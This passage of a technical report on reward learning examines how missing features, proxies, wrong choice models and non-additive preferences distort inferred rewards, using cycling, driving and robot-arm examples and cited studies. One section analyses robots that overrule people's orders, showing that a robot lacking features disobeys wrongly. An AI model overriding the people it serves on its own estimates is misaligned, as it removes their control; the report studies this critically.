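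For the driver with a true weight of −0.5 on main roads, the pooled fit is −0.43. The sign is now right, but the weight is too close to zero, even though lighting and road type are uncorrelated across the two towns combined. The same shrinkage occurs in discrete choice models. In a linear model, leaving out a variable that is uncorrelated with the others doesn't bias their coefficients. In logit models, as *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) explains, the omitted variable adds unexplained variation, and because the model fixes the scale of its noise, the remaining coefficients shrink. For the same reason, a logistic model that omits a relevant variable gives a biased treatment effect even in a randomized trial.

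Varied data help much more when the true feature is visible but correlated with another. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally if not. In the demonstrations, each motion usually appeared with a particular background color, and the robot succeeded only 44% of the time when the background didn't match. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised this to 84%. The robot was copying actions instead of learning a reward, but the same logic applies because its cameras could already see the stacked book.

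Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, study an even more confounded case, in which the large object always has one color and the small one another. A reward based on color fits every comparison as well as a reward based on size. The problem is ambiguity rather than misspecification, so one extra piece of information can resolve it. Hwang and colleagues used people's stated reasons, such as wanting the large box, to steer the reward model towards the relevant feature. This improved the accuracy of the learned reward under changed conditions by up to 1.5 times compared with the alternatives they tested.

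Designers can also create the variation themselves. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, add ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in an irrelevant feature. Each response wins half the time, so any weight on that feature makes the model's predictions worse. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, looked for the most useful ties. In one of their tasks, a language model recommends hotels, and seven irrelevant fields, such as the building's age, correlate positively with quality in training and negatively in the test. Test accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties selected for how strongly the model favored one of the two equal responses, and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, with emojis as the irrelevant feature, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

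To build a tie, however, someone has to know that two options are equally good. For the eight routes, this would mean pairing a main road with a side road that has the same lighting, so someone would need a record of lighting. A reply in the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first of these papers, concedes that if the best available measure of quality is itself a proxy, ties can shrink the weight on worse proxies but cannot take the learner beyond that measure.

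Variation between demonstrators can even add correlations. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) point out that experts who share a goal still have different habits. Pooling their demonstrations under one label associates the states they visit out of habit with expert behavior. Ovinnikov and colleagues keep groups of demonstrations separate and penalize rewards whose relation to expert behavior changes from group to group. Comparing the two towns this way would at least reveal a problem, because the same driver gets a weight of 0.80 in one and −0.80 in the other.

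### Proxies and irrelevant features

A feature can also receive weight just because it fits noise. Suppose the learner's map records whether a route's name starts with a vowel, and this is equally common among all four kinds of route. The fitted weight on this feature is typically about 0.2 away from zero after 100 trips and about 0.02 away after 10,000, while the weight on main roads settles at 0.80.

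Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveys what people mean when they call one variable a proxy for another, mostly in decisions about people. The elements he identifies include that the variable is associated with the target, that the model uses the variable, that it doesn't use the target itself, and that it uses the variable because it doesn't use the target. All four hold for road type. If we add lighting to the learner's features, the weight on main roads drops to exactly zero and lighting gets its true weight of 2. Lighting isn't associated with the vowel feature, so adding it wouldn't change the weight the vowel feature got by chance.

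In their analysis of training with comparisons, Moya and colleagues prove that irrelevant features generally keep some weight even with unlimited data. When weights are small, the fitted weights are 2Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the average difference in features between the preferred and rejected responses, and Σ is the average outer product of these differences with themselves. An irrelevant feature gains weight if preferred responses have more of it on average, or if it correlates with a feature that matters.

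These two effects can cancel. If people choose according to the noisy-choice model and the features include everything they care about, then μ is ½Σ times the true weights, and the fit returns the true weights, with zero on every irrelevant feature. So if an irrelevant feature keeps a nonzero weight as the data grow, the model is wrong in some way. It may be missing a feature, for example, or people may choose with a different kind of noise.

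The usual safeguard against fitting noise is to test the model on data it hasn't seen. This works for the vowel feature, which makes predictions on new trips worse by about 0.005 nats per trip after a fit on 100 trips. The test doesn't screen out the proxy, road type, because road type helps predict what the driver does. Its weight of 0.80 improves predictions on new trips by 0.07 nats per trip compared with a weight of zero, so a designer who keeps the features that improve held-out predictions will keep road type.

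## How consistent behavior comes to look like noise

The learner put weight on road type because it correlated with lighting, the missing feature. If no visible feature correlates with the missing one, a misspecified learner instead lowers its estimate of how reliably the demonstrator chooses. A person who follows a strict rule can then appear to choose at random.

### The cyclist and the shaded route

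Suppose a cyclist always takes a shaded route over a sunny one, but the learner's only feature is route length. The routes always differ by 1 kilometer, and the shaded one is shorter on half of the trips, so the cyclist takes the shorter route half the time. The maximum likelihood weight on length is therefore 0, and the fitted model gives each route a probability of ½. Its log loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per trip, the same as for a coin toss, although a model that included shade could predict every choice.

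Now suppose the cyclist also cares about length. A saved kilometer is worth 1 point, shade is worth v points, and the cyclist follows the noisy-choice model with β = 1. With v = 2, the cyclist takes the shorter route 95% of the time when it is shaded and 27% of the time when it is not. The average is 61%, and the fitted weight is the log odds of 61%, which is 0.45.

| Value of shade, v | Trips on the better route | Trips on the shorter route | Fitted weight on length |
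|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 84% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 97% | 52% | 0.08 |

As shade matters more, the cyclist picks the truly better route more often, and the choices look more random to the learner. Haug and colleagues' Proposition 1 describes a related effect, in which optimal behavior looks suboptimal when some features are hidden from the learner.

Because β and the size of the weights have the same effect, a fitted weight of 0.45 could mean either a mild preference or an unreliable cyclist. To estimate reliability separately, the learner has to fix the length of the weight vector. With the length fixed at 1, the estimate of β falls from 1 at the top of the table to 0.08 at the bottom.

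### Repeated menus

If each pair of routes appears only once in the learner's data, no test on that data can distinguish the cyclist who prefers shade from one who tosses a coin. When the routes are described only by length, both cyclists' choices are independent and split evenly, so more trips of this kind would not help.

Repeated menus help distinguish consistent choices from noise. If the cyclist faces the same two routes on ten mornings and takes the shaded one every time, coin tosses would produce ten identical choices, whichever the route, with probability 1/512. With only one pair of routes, the learner could still explain the choices by a large weight on length. But if there are ten pairs, each seen ten times, and the shaded route is the shorter one in five of them, the best weight on length is 0 again. Coin tosses would be unanimous for all ten pairs with probability about 1 in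 10²⁷.

The test also works when the cyclist's choices are noisy. A cyclist who takes the shaded route 88% of the time makes the same choice on two visits to the same pair of routes 79% of the time, compared with 50% for a cyclist who chooses at random. With 50 pairs seen twice each, this difference is about four standard errors. The learner can run the test without knowing what the missing feature is.

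However, repeated menus can reveal a missing feature only if it stays the same between visits. Suppose a hill shades one route in the morning and the other in the evening, and the data don't include the time. A cyclist who always takes the shaded route, and rides equally often at both times, will appear to choose each route half the time. Repeated menus also can't show why a choice is consistent, because habit would produce the same record as a love of shade.

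### Inferring the weights and β together

Many methods fix β in advance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, instead have a robot infer β and the weights together. Their features are costs, so a trajectory τ has a probability proportional to exp(−β w·φ(τ)), with w of length 1. The robot starts with a joint belief b(w, β) and updates it after each demonstration:

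b′(w, β) ∝ P(τ | w, β) · b(w, β).

To make this computable, they allowed 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. They approximated the normalizing sum with 1,500 trajectories, each optimized for random weights.

For the cyclist, we use the same nine values of β and two possible weights, one favoring short routes and one favoring long routes. All combinations start out equally likely. If a cyclist takes the shorter route on all ten trips, the learner assigns 99.9% probability to a preference for short routes and 99% to β being at least 3. If the cyclist who prefers shade takes the shorter route on five of ten trips, the two weights remain equally likely, and the learner assigns 93% probability to β being 0.3 or less.

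When β is close to 0, all weights make the choices about equally likely, so the data hardly change the learner's belief about the weights. A learner with a fixed β can't lower it to avoid overconfidence. Suppose the cyclist, who cares about shade, happens to take the shorter route on six of ten trips. With β fixed at 10, the odds that the cyclist prefers short routes are e²⁰ to 1, or about 485 million to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1 when β is inferred.

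Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features measure how fast the arm moves, how far it is from the table and how close it comes to the laptop. The researchers simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, and the robot's belief peaked at the correct weights and the highest β. When a person demonstrated the same preference, the belief still peaked at the correct weights, but the peak was lower and at a smaller β. The researchers then simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature. Its belief spread almost evenly over all 19 weight vectors, at the lowest values of β. This demonstration had no more noise than the first, so the low β came from the missing feature alone.

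They then collected demonstrations from 12 people in each of four situations:

- **Avoiding the laptop, a feature the robot had.** Ten of the 12 demonstrations led to a high β and the right weights. When the robot used all 12 together, the most likely β fell from 100 to about 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop.
- **Avoiding the person's body, a feature the robot lacked.** The robot inferred a low β for all weights, and combining the demonstrations strengthened this conclusion.
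- **Avoiding the body from a different starting point.** Some people's paths also kept well away from the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred a strong wish to avoid the laptop, with a high β. This is the proxy effect from the eight-route town, and β gives no warning of it.
- **Staying close to the table, a feature the robot had.** A single demonstration didn't produce a clear peak. The feature sums the distance along the whole path, so the best path drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. All 12 demonstrations together led to the right weights.

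A low β can thus come from a missing feature, careless demonstrations, or a feature whose formula differs from what people have in mind. β is also a single number for the whole demonstration. Merker and colleagues instead use a separate β for each feature, and a value near 0 marks a feature that received too little attention in the demonstrations.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask for clarification if the estimated β is low for all weights, while a robot doing a task alone could ignore input it can't explain.

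### Learning from a push

People also correct robots by pushing them during a task. The robot then has to update its weights almost immediately, which leaves too little time for the joint calculation, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was.

The robot first computes how a push u would deform its planned path and what features the new path would have. Then it finds u*, the gentlest push that would have led to the same features. Under the noisy-choice model, pushes that lead to the same features have probabilities proportional to exp(−βλ‖u‖²), where λ measures how much people mind the effort. With a Gaussian approximation for the normalizing integral, the log-likelihood of the push is

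−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + a constant,

where k is the number of dimensions of a push. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

For example, suppose pushes have two dimensions, λ = 1, and the robot's only feature is the height of the cup, which sideways pushes don't affect. A push of 1 unit down and 0.3 sideways gives β̂ = 2/(2 × 0.09) ≈ 11, so the person probably wanted the cup lower. A push of 1 unit down and 3 sideways gives β̂ = 2/(2 × 9) ≈ 0.11, so the person was probably after something else and lowered the cup as a side effect.

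The robot then updates its weights by

new w = old w − α · p · (features of the deformed path − features of the planned path),

where α is a step size and p is the probability that some weights on the robot's features explain the push. Earlier methods implicitly set p = 1 for every push. Here p depends on β̂ and on how well the new features fit the robot's weights. To relate β̂ to p, the researchers recorded single pushes from 12 people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew which pushes concerned a feature the robot had. β̂ was significantly higher for those pushes (p-value 0.0017). The other pushes also changed the robot's features noticeably, so a robot with p = 1 would have learned from them by mistake.

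In the main experiment, another 12 people corrected the robot in four tasks. In two, it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each error, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant used both the new method and one with a fixed β, in random order and without knowing how either worked. The researchers showed participants the path they should teach, so that everyone had the same goal.

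When the robot lacked the feature, the new method ended up significantly closer to the features of the desired path (p = 0.001), and its weights moved around less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, the methods didn't differ significantly on either measure (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.16). In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. We should expect those ratings, because a robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle still holds the cup at the wrong angle. The study was small, with 12 participants, ten of whom had a technical background.

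### Orders that no weights can justify

A robot that treats unexplained behavior as noise may also start overruling people. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order in every round, estimates the person's weights from all orders so far and then takes the action that is best under its estimate. People sometimes give the wrong order, with noise that follows the noisy-choice model. (The paper's β is a temperature, the inverse of the β in this report, so a higher value means a noisier person.)

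If the robot has the right features, it can benefit the person by disobeying. Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. The cyclist example shows how a missing feature reverses this result. Suppose the cyclist values shade at 2 points and each saved kilometer at 1, and orders a self-driving bicycle taxi to take one of the two routes.

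| Robot | Average reward per trip |
|---|---|
| Sees length and shade, takes the best route | 2.50 |
| Always obeys the cyclist's noisy orders | 2.29 |
| Sees only length, takes the shorter route | 2.00 |

The robot whose only feature is route length treats the cyclist's orders for longer, shaded routes as mistakes and corrects them, which loses 0.29 points per trip.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with the correct features. They still earned more than they would have by always obeying, and their advantage eventually reached its maximum because their estimates still converged to the true weights. Milli and colleagues conclude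 that it is far better to include too many features than too few.

A single order can sometimes reveal a missing feature. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Their values are −(w₁ + w₂), 0 and w₁ + w₂, so no weights make the middle action strictly the best. If the person orders it, a robot that follows its estimate won't carry out the order unless the actions tie.

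A robot that uses maximum likelihood, with a generous limit on the size of the weights, follows its first order exactly when some weights make that action the best. If such weights exist, scaling them up raises the probability of the order past ½ and towards 1. The maximum likelihood weights must give the order at least as high a probability, so they make it the most likely action, which under the noisy-choice model is also the best one.

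A robot can therefore test whether it is missing features. For the first B rounds, it obeys every order. After each one, it fits weights to that order alone, as if it were the first, and checks whether it would have obeyed under those weights. If it would have obeyed nearly all of the orders, it starts to act on its estimates. Otherwise it probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, with B = 10, this robot did better than the plain maximum likelihood robot when features were missing and equally well when none were. Robots that start from a prior over weights can't use the test, because the prior can lead them to reject a first order even when some weights justify it.

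The test has little power if the robot has many features compared with the number of actions. With ten actions and one visible feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values can be the best, so the other eight would fail the test. With ten actions and nine or more features in general position, every action is the best under some weights, so every action passes, however many other features are missing. Both of the cyclist's routes also pass, since some weight on length justifies either choice. The inconsistency shows up only across trips.

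### Measuring how much information may be missing

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) starts with a medical example in which doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard learner infers that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. The data are equally consistent with the doctors being right every time and the records lacking the factor that determines their choice. The choice between these explanations depends on whether we trust the records or the doctors more.

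Benac and colleagues assume the doctors chose well and ask how much the reward would have to change from one patient to the next for all recorded actions to look nearly optimal. They first fit a single reward function to everyone's data. They then freeze it and give each trajectory its own adjustments, which raise or lower the reward of particular actions in particular regions of the recorded states. A penalty keeps the adjustments small, and their average total size is the measure of missing information. The adjustments enter the reward with a fixed scale. Otherwise the method could shrink them and compensate with a larger multiplier, the same ambiguity as between β and the weights.

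In the simulated navigation tasks, an agent turns left or right depending on a hidden variable. Another experiment used records of 1,684 intensive care stays in which clinicians treated low blood pressure, and hid some of the features from the learner.

| Data | Actions matched by the shared reward | Actions matched with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, one hidden variable | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
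| Two turns, the same hidden variable | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Two turns, two hidden variables | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |

For the navigation tasks, the percentages cover only the places where the agent chooses a turn. Elsewhere the shared reward already matched nearly every action. The size of the adjustments depends on the number of hidden variables rather than the number of turns, because one adjustment can explain several decisions in the same trajectory. This uses the same information as the cyclist's repeated menus. In a cancer treatment simulator, the size grew from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more features.

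The better match is weak evidence by itself, because each intensive care stay has 120 possible adjustments and about 59 decisions on average, although the penalty keeps many of the adjustments close to zero. The change in the size of the adjustments when the researchers hide a useful feature is more informative. The size for the full records, 5.6, has no such comparison, and any real mistakes by clinicians would add to it. Benac and colleagues also caution that the method may be hard to apply when states have many dimensions.

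### A wrong model of how people choose

A demonstrator can also look noisy to a learner that has every relevant feature, if the learner's model of how people choose is wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate showed which errors in this model are harmless. If the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality and needs to recover how the true reward ranks all policies, the only harmless error is a wrong β, which only rescales the inferred reward. If it only needs the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann assumption is harmless for any demonstrator who takes every action at least sometimes and the best actions most often. If the learner instead assumes perfect optimality, no error is harmless.

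In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, on a scale from 0 for the same ranking of policies to 1 for the opposite ranking. They found that, for the standard models, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities rules out any guarantee that this distance is below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated rewards.

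The result for the discount factor follows from a short calculation. A learner that assumes a discount factor γ₁ can't tell a reward R from R plus the shaping term γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the true factor is γ₂, this term equals ordinary shaping under γ₂ plus (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′). With γ₁ = 0.99, γ₂ = 0.98 and a potential Φ of 1,000 in some state, the inferred reward may include a spurious 10 points for every visit to that state. The potential can be arbitrarily large, so the error can be too.

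Small changes in the demonstrator's policy can be just as harmful. Two demonstrators with very weak, opposite preferences both choose almost at random, so their policies are nearly identical even though they rank all options in opposite order. The learner's inferred weights are therefore least reliable when its estimate of β is low.

These are worst-case results and may not hold for a restricted class of rewards, such as weighted sums of a few features. They also assume that the true reward is in the learner's class and that the learner never observes a policy its model rules out, so they don't cover missing features. A noisy demonstrator's behavior can fail to fit the model only if a restricted class, such as a feature span, rules some policies out.

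The learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both infers that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, robots that assumed the person had fewer options than they really had tended to become overconfident, and robots that assumed more tended to become underconfident. If the person would make the same choice from the real set and the assumed set, and both errors are equally likely, the expected loss is exactly zero, because each case where one error hurts is matched by a case where the opposite error helps equally. When the two sets only partly overlapped and the best option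 was one the person didn't have, the average loss was much higher than in the other cases, and the worst cases were about ten times as bad. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set, and the robot infers the opposite of the true reward. By contrast, a robot can easily detect a choice outside its assumed set, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on a safe default.

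Observing repeated choices from the same menu doesn't reveal whether a person is unaware of an option or the reward model is missing a feature. A cyclist who has never heard of the shortcut takes the long route every morning, just like one who loves the shade on the long route. Showing both cyclists the shortcut and watching which route they take next could tell them apart.

Learning the choice model from the same data doesn't solve the problem either. A cyclist who likes shade and always picks the best route behaves exactly like one who likes sun and always picks the worst. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner that prefers simple explanations can't rule out such degenerate pairs of reward and choice model. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong choice models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models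 reduced those errors.

### When the misfit disappears

Bobu and colleagues concede that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong choice model. They say perhaps its biggest limitation is that the robot's reward class may lack the true reward but still explain the person's input fairly well. A more flexible class makes this more likely.

Suppose the learner records ten features of each of the cyclist's routes, all unrelated to shade. We can then use a standard counting argument for linear classifiers to calculate the probability that some weights on these features make every observed choice optimal.

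| Trips | Probability that some weights explain every choice |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 40 | About 0.05% |

After ten trips, the learner always finds weights that fit perfectly, so it infers a high β and is confident in ten weights unrelated to the cyclist's preferences. A learner with length as its only feature would have inferred a β near 0 and kept its prior. Extra features help Milli and colleagues' robot in the long run, but with few data they can hide the evidence that a feature is missing.

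Bobu and colleagues point out that a wrong reward is less likely to explain all the data as the data become more plentiful and varied. The table shows this for a class with ten weights. But if the learner has a separate weight for every route, it can explain a perfectly consistent cyclist after any number of trips, and β will stay high.

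## Preferences over combinations of features and over context

A learner can misread people even when its data contain everything they care about, if their reward depends on how the features combine. For example, a driver charging an electric car needs both a charger and a free space beside it, and either one alone is useless. This preference is conjunctive, meaning that it is for a combination of features and is not the sum of preferences for each feature.

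### Why no weights express a conjunction

Let a be 1 if a place has a charger and b be 1 if it has a free space. The driver's reward R(a, b) is 1 if both hold and 0 otherwise. Now take the contrast

R(1,1) − R(1,0) − R(0,1) + R(0,0).

For the driver it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For a weighted sum w₀ + w₁a + w₂b it is

(w₀ + w₁ + w₂) − (w₀ + w₁) − (w₀ + w₂) + w₀ = 0,

whatever the weights are, so no weighted sum equals the driver's reward.

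The contrast also limits how close a weighted sum can come. If the sum is within ε of the true reward at all four kinds of place, the two contrasts differ by at most 4ε. They differ by 1, so ε is at least 1/4. The sum −1/4 + a/2 + b/2 reaches this limit:

| Place | True reward | Weighted sum | True reward minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger and space | 1 | 3/4 | +1/4 |
| Charger only | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
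| Space only | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Neither | 0 | −1/4 | +1/4 |

In an endless task, the constant −1/4 is potential shaping. If the task can end and the features include no constant, the smallest possible error is 1/3, reached by giving each feature a weight of 1/3.

Shaping doesn't let the reward class represent this preference either. If the driver makes one final choice of place, an equivalent reward has to rate the last three places equally. That forces both weights to 0, so the place with both a charger and a space gets the same rating as the others.

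A planner that uses the closest sum will pursue one feature without the other. It values an occupied charger 1/2 point above a place with neither feature, so it will accept a 0.4-point penalty for a detour to reach one, and the driver gains nothing. It also avoids risks worth taking. Suppose one car park always has space but no charger, while another has both on 40% of days and neither on the rest. The driver's expected reward is 0 at the first and 0.4 at the second. The planner scores the first at 0.25 and the second at 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so it picks the first.

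Feature matching works here if the driver always goes to a place with both features, because only a learner that does the same has feature averages of (1, 1). But if the driver charges on half of the days and stays at home on the others, the averages are (½, ½), and a learner can match them by alternating between an occupied charger and a plain car park. The driver earns ½ per day and the learner earns 0. The loss of ½ per day equals 2 × ¼, the maximum that the loss bound for imperfect features allows.

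A maximum entropy learner has the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Suppose there is one place of each kind and the driver picks with probability proportional to exp(2R), which gives the place with both features 71% of the time and each other place about 10%. The fitted weights are 1.43 on each feature, and the fitted model's remaining divergence from the driver's choices is only 0.06 nats, compared with 0.25 for the eight routes. If the place with both features closes, the driver chooses uniformly at random among the other three and goes to the place with neither feature a third of the time, while the fitted model predicts 11%.

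### Speed on the motorway and beside a school

A preference that reverses with context has the same structure. Suppose a driver earns 1 point for going fast on a motorway, loses 1 for going fast beside a school, and earns 0 for going slowly on either road. Going fast rather than slowly changes the reward by 1 on the motorway and by −1 beside the school, a difference of 2. The closest weighted sum is therefore off by at least 1/2. The sum that attains this error has a weight of 1 on being on a motorway and 0 on speed.

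With β = 1, the driver goes fast on 73% of motorway trips and 27% of school trips. The learner has features for both speed and road type. But the driver is already on the road when choosing a speed, so the weight on road type adds the same amount to both options and doesn't affect the choice. The learner therefore has to fit both roads with a single weight on speed.

| Motorway's share of trips | Trips driven fast | Fitted weight on speed | What a planner does beside the school |
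|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | −0.78 | Goes slowly |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | Either |
| 67% | 58% | 0.31 | Goes fast |
| 90% | 68% | 0.78 | Goes fast |

The fitted weight is close to the average of +1 and −1, weighted by the number of trips of each kind. If the numbers are equal, the driver looks indifferent to speed, even if the driver never makes a mistake. If most trips are on the motorway, the weight is nearly right for the motorway, but the planner speeds past the school.

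A designer can find this error in the data by comparing the model's predictions with the driver's choices on each road separately. That was impossible for shade, which the data didn't include. It is hard to know which combinations to check, though, because ten features already form 45 pairs.

### Which preferences are additive

In decision theory, an additive value function sums a separate score for each attribute. With three or more attributes, such a function can represent a person's preferences if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that trade-offs among any group of attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer (2021) state this theorem in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* and credit it to Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) and Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook.

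One direction is easy to prove. If value is a sum, an attribute on which two options agree adds the same amount to both and cancels from the comparison. The other direction needs technical assumptions. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) explain in *Multiattribute Utility Theory* that the attributes must vary finely enough for a change in one to offset a change in another. Yes-or-no features don't vary this finely. With only two attributes, the theorem also needs an additional condition on indifferent options.

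Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, give an example that fails the test. Evaluators compare two students. One has 90 in physics and 60 in languages, and the other has 60 in physics and 90 in languages. If both have 40 in mathematics, the evaluators prefer the physicist, because a student who is weak in one science should be strong in the other. If both have 80 in mathematics, they prefer the linguist. In an additive model the mathematics scores cancel, so the first preference requires

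v_P(90) + v_L(60) > v_P(60) + v_L(90),

and the second requires the opposite. No scoring curves v_P and v_L satisfy both, let alone weights. A learner that sees equally many comparisons of each kind gives physics and languages the same weight and treats every choice as a coin toss.

Even a preference that passes this test may not have an additive reward. Smith and Dyer's example is the value q × √l × u(c), where q is a person's quality of life, from 0.2 to 1, l is the number of years lived, and u(c) depends on consumption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an additive function ranks all outcomes correctly when they are certain. But a policy usually leads to several outcomes with different probabilities, and averaging the logarithms can rank policies differently from averaging the values.

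With u(c) fixed at 1, a gamble with equal odds of perfect health for 49 years or quality 0.2 for 4 years is worth (7 + 0.4)/2 = 3.7. Swapping the two durations gives a gamble worth (2 + 1.4)/2 = 1.7. Under any additive reward, the two gambles have the same value. Abdellaoui and Gonzales call attributes additively independent if people are indifferent between all such pairs of gambles. This indifference means that the contrast is zero.

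Designers who ask about one attribute at a time can miss preferences over combinations of attributes. Smith and Dyer show that if an analyst asks which quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6. Similar questions about the other attributes lead the analyst to a weighted sum of q, √l and u(c), which can rank lives in the wrong order.

### Adding products of features

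The simplest repair is to add the missing combination to the feature map. Any function of two yes-or-no features has the form

R(a, b) = R(0,0) + [R(1,0) − R(0,0)]·a + [R(0,1) − R(0,0)]·b + (contrast)·ab.

Adding the product ab as a third feature puts the charging driver's reward in the span, with a weight of 1 on ab and 0 on the rest. In general, each conjunction's weight is an alternating sum of rewards like the contrast. Grabisch and Labreuche explain that this expansion always exists and is unique, so a learner that has every conjunction as a feature can represent any reward that depends only on the original features.

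The drawback of giving every conjunction of features its own weight is that n features require 2ⁿ − 1 weights, one for each non-empty subset.

| Yes-or-no features | Single features only | With all pairs | With all conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 |

Ten binary features have 1,024 possible combinations, so a reward function with 1,023 weights and a constant can assign each one a separate reward. The learner then has no basis for generalizing from one combination to another.

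A common compromise is to include pairs of features but no larger combinations. If the true reward is 1 when three binary features are all present and 0 otherwise, the best sum of single-feature terms has a maximum error of 1/3. Adding terms for the three pairs reduces it to 1/8. No choice of weights does better, because the alternating sum over the eight feature combinations is 1 for the true reward and 0 for any model built from single features and pairs. The absolute errors on those eight combinations must therefore total at least 1.

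Abdellaoui and Gonzales describe a much simpler form with one interaction constant, k. For two attributes, the value is u₁ + u₂ + k·u₁u₂. If each is worth 1 alone and the two are worth 3 together, k is 1, and the attributes are complements. If they are worth 1.5 together, k is −0.5, and they are substitutes. The same constant is used for any number of attributes, so all pairs must be complements or all must be substitutes.

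A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so the reward is f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. This model can represent the earlier reward for the middle lane, because a curve over the lane number can peak in the middle. Conjunctions still require terms that take several features at once, because the contrast is zero for any sum of one-feature curves. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) adds such terms only for groups of features that appear to interact.

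Decision theorists call this form generalized additive independence. If each of ten yes-or-no features interacts only with its neighbors in a chain, 19 weights are enough, 10 for the features and 9 for the neighboring pairs. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) represents these patterns of interaction as graphs. It proves that if a utility function can be written without each of several interactions separately, it can be written without all of them together, so a designer can rule out interactions one at a time. Algorithms can also build conjunctions of features from demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes one such algorithm by Levine and colleagues.

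The terms of such a model are hard to interpret individually. Grabisch and Labreuche give the example x₂ + x₁x₃ + max(x₁, x₂), a utility that never falls when an attribute improves. A standard way of splitting it gives the equivalent 2x₂ + x₁(x₃ + 1) − min(x₁, x₂), whose last term falls when x₁ and x₂ improve together, making that improvement look bad. They prove that, under some conditions, a utility with only terms for single attributes and pairs can always be split into terms that never decrease when an attribute improves.

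Another option is a formula that couples all the features without a weight for each combination. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that falls as the squared distance between a state's features and a learned point grows. With ordinary distance, this reward would be a sum of one-feature curves, so its contrast would be zero, but the paper measures distance in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which the features interact.

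The experiments used grids where the reward is +1 near objects of both of two particular colors, −1 near the first color alone and 0 elsewhere. The contrast is 2, so an additive model of the two distances must be off by at least 1/2 for some combination. On grids of 32 by 32 cells with 50 objects, the hyperbolic versions did better than linear maximum entropy learning, a neural network and the version with ordinary distance.

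Rusu and colleagues also fitted the models to the paths of people walking through a museum gallery with 13 exhibits. The best hyperbolic model predicted held-out paths most accurately, using 15 parameters where the neural network used 1,601. When they subtracted the best additive approximation from each learned reward, only the hyperbolic models had anything left over. This is weak evidence that visitors care about combinations of exhibits, because the hyperbolic formula produces interactions for almost any parameter values. The dataset was also small, with 18 paths for training and 4 for testing.

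### Weights that depend on context

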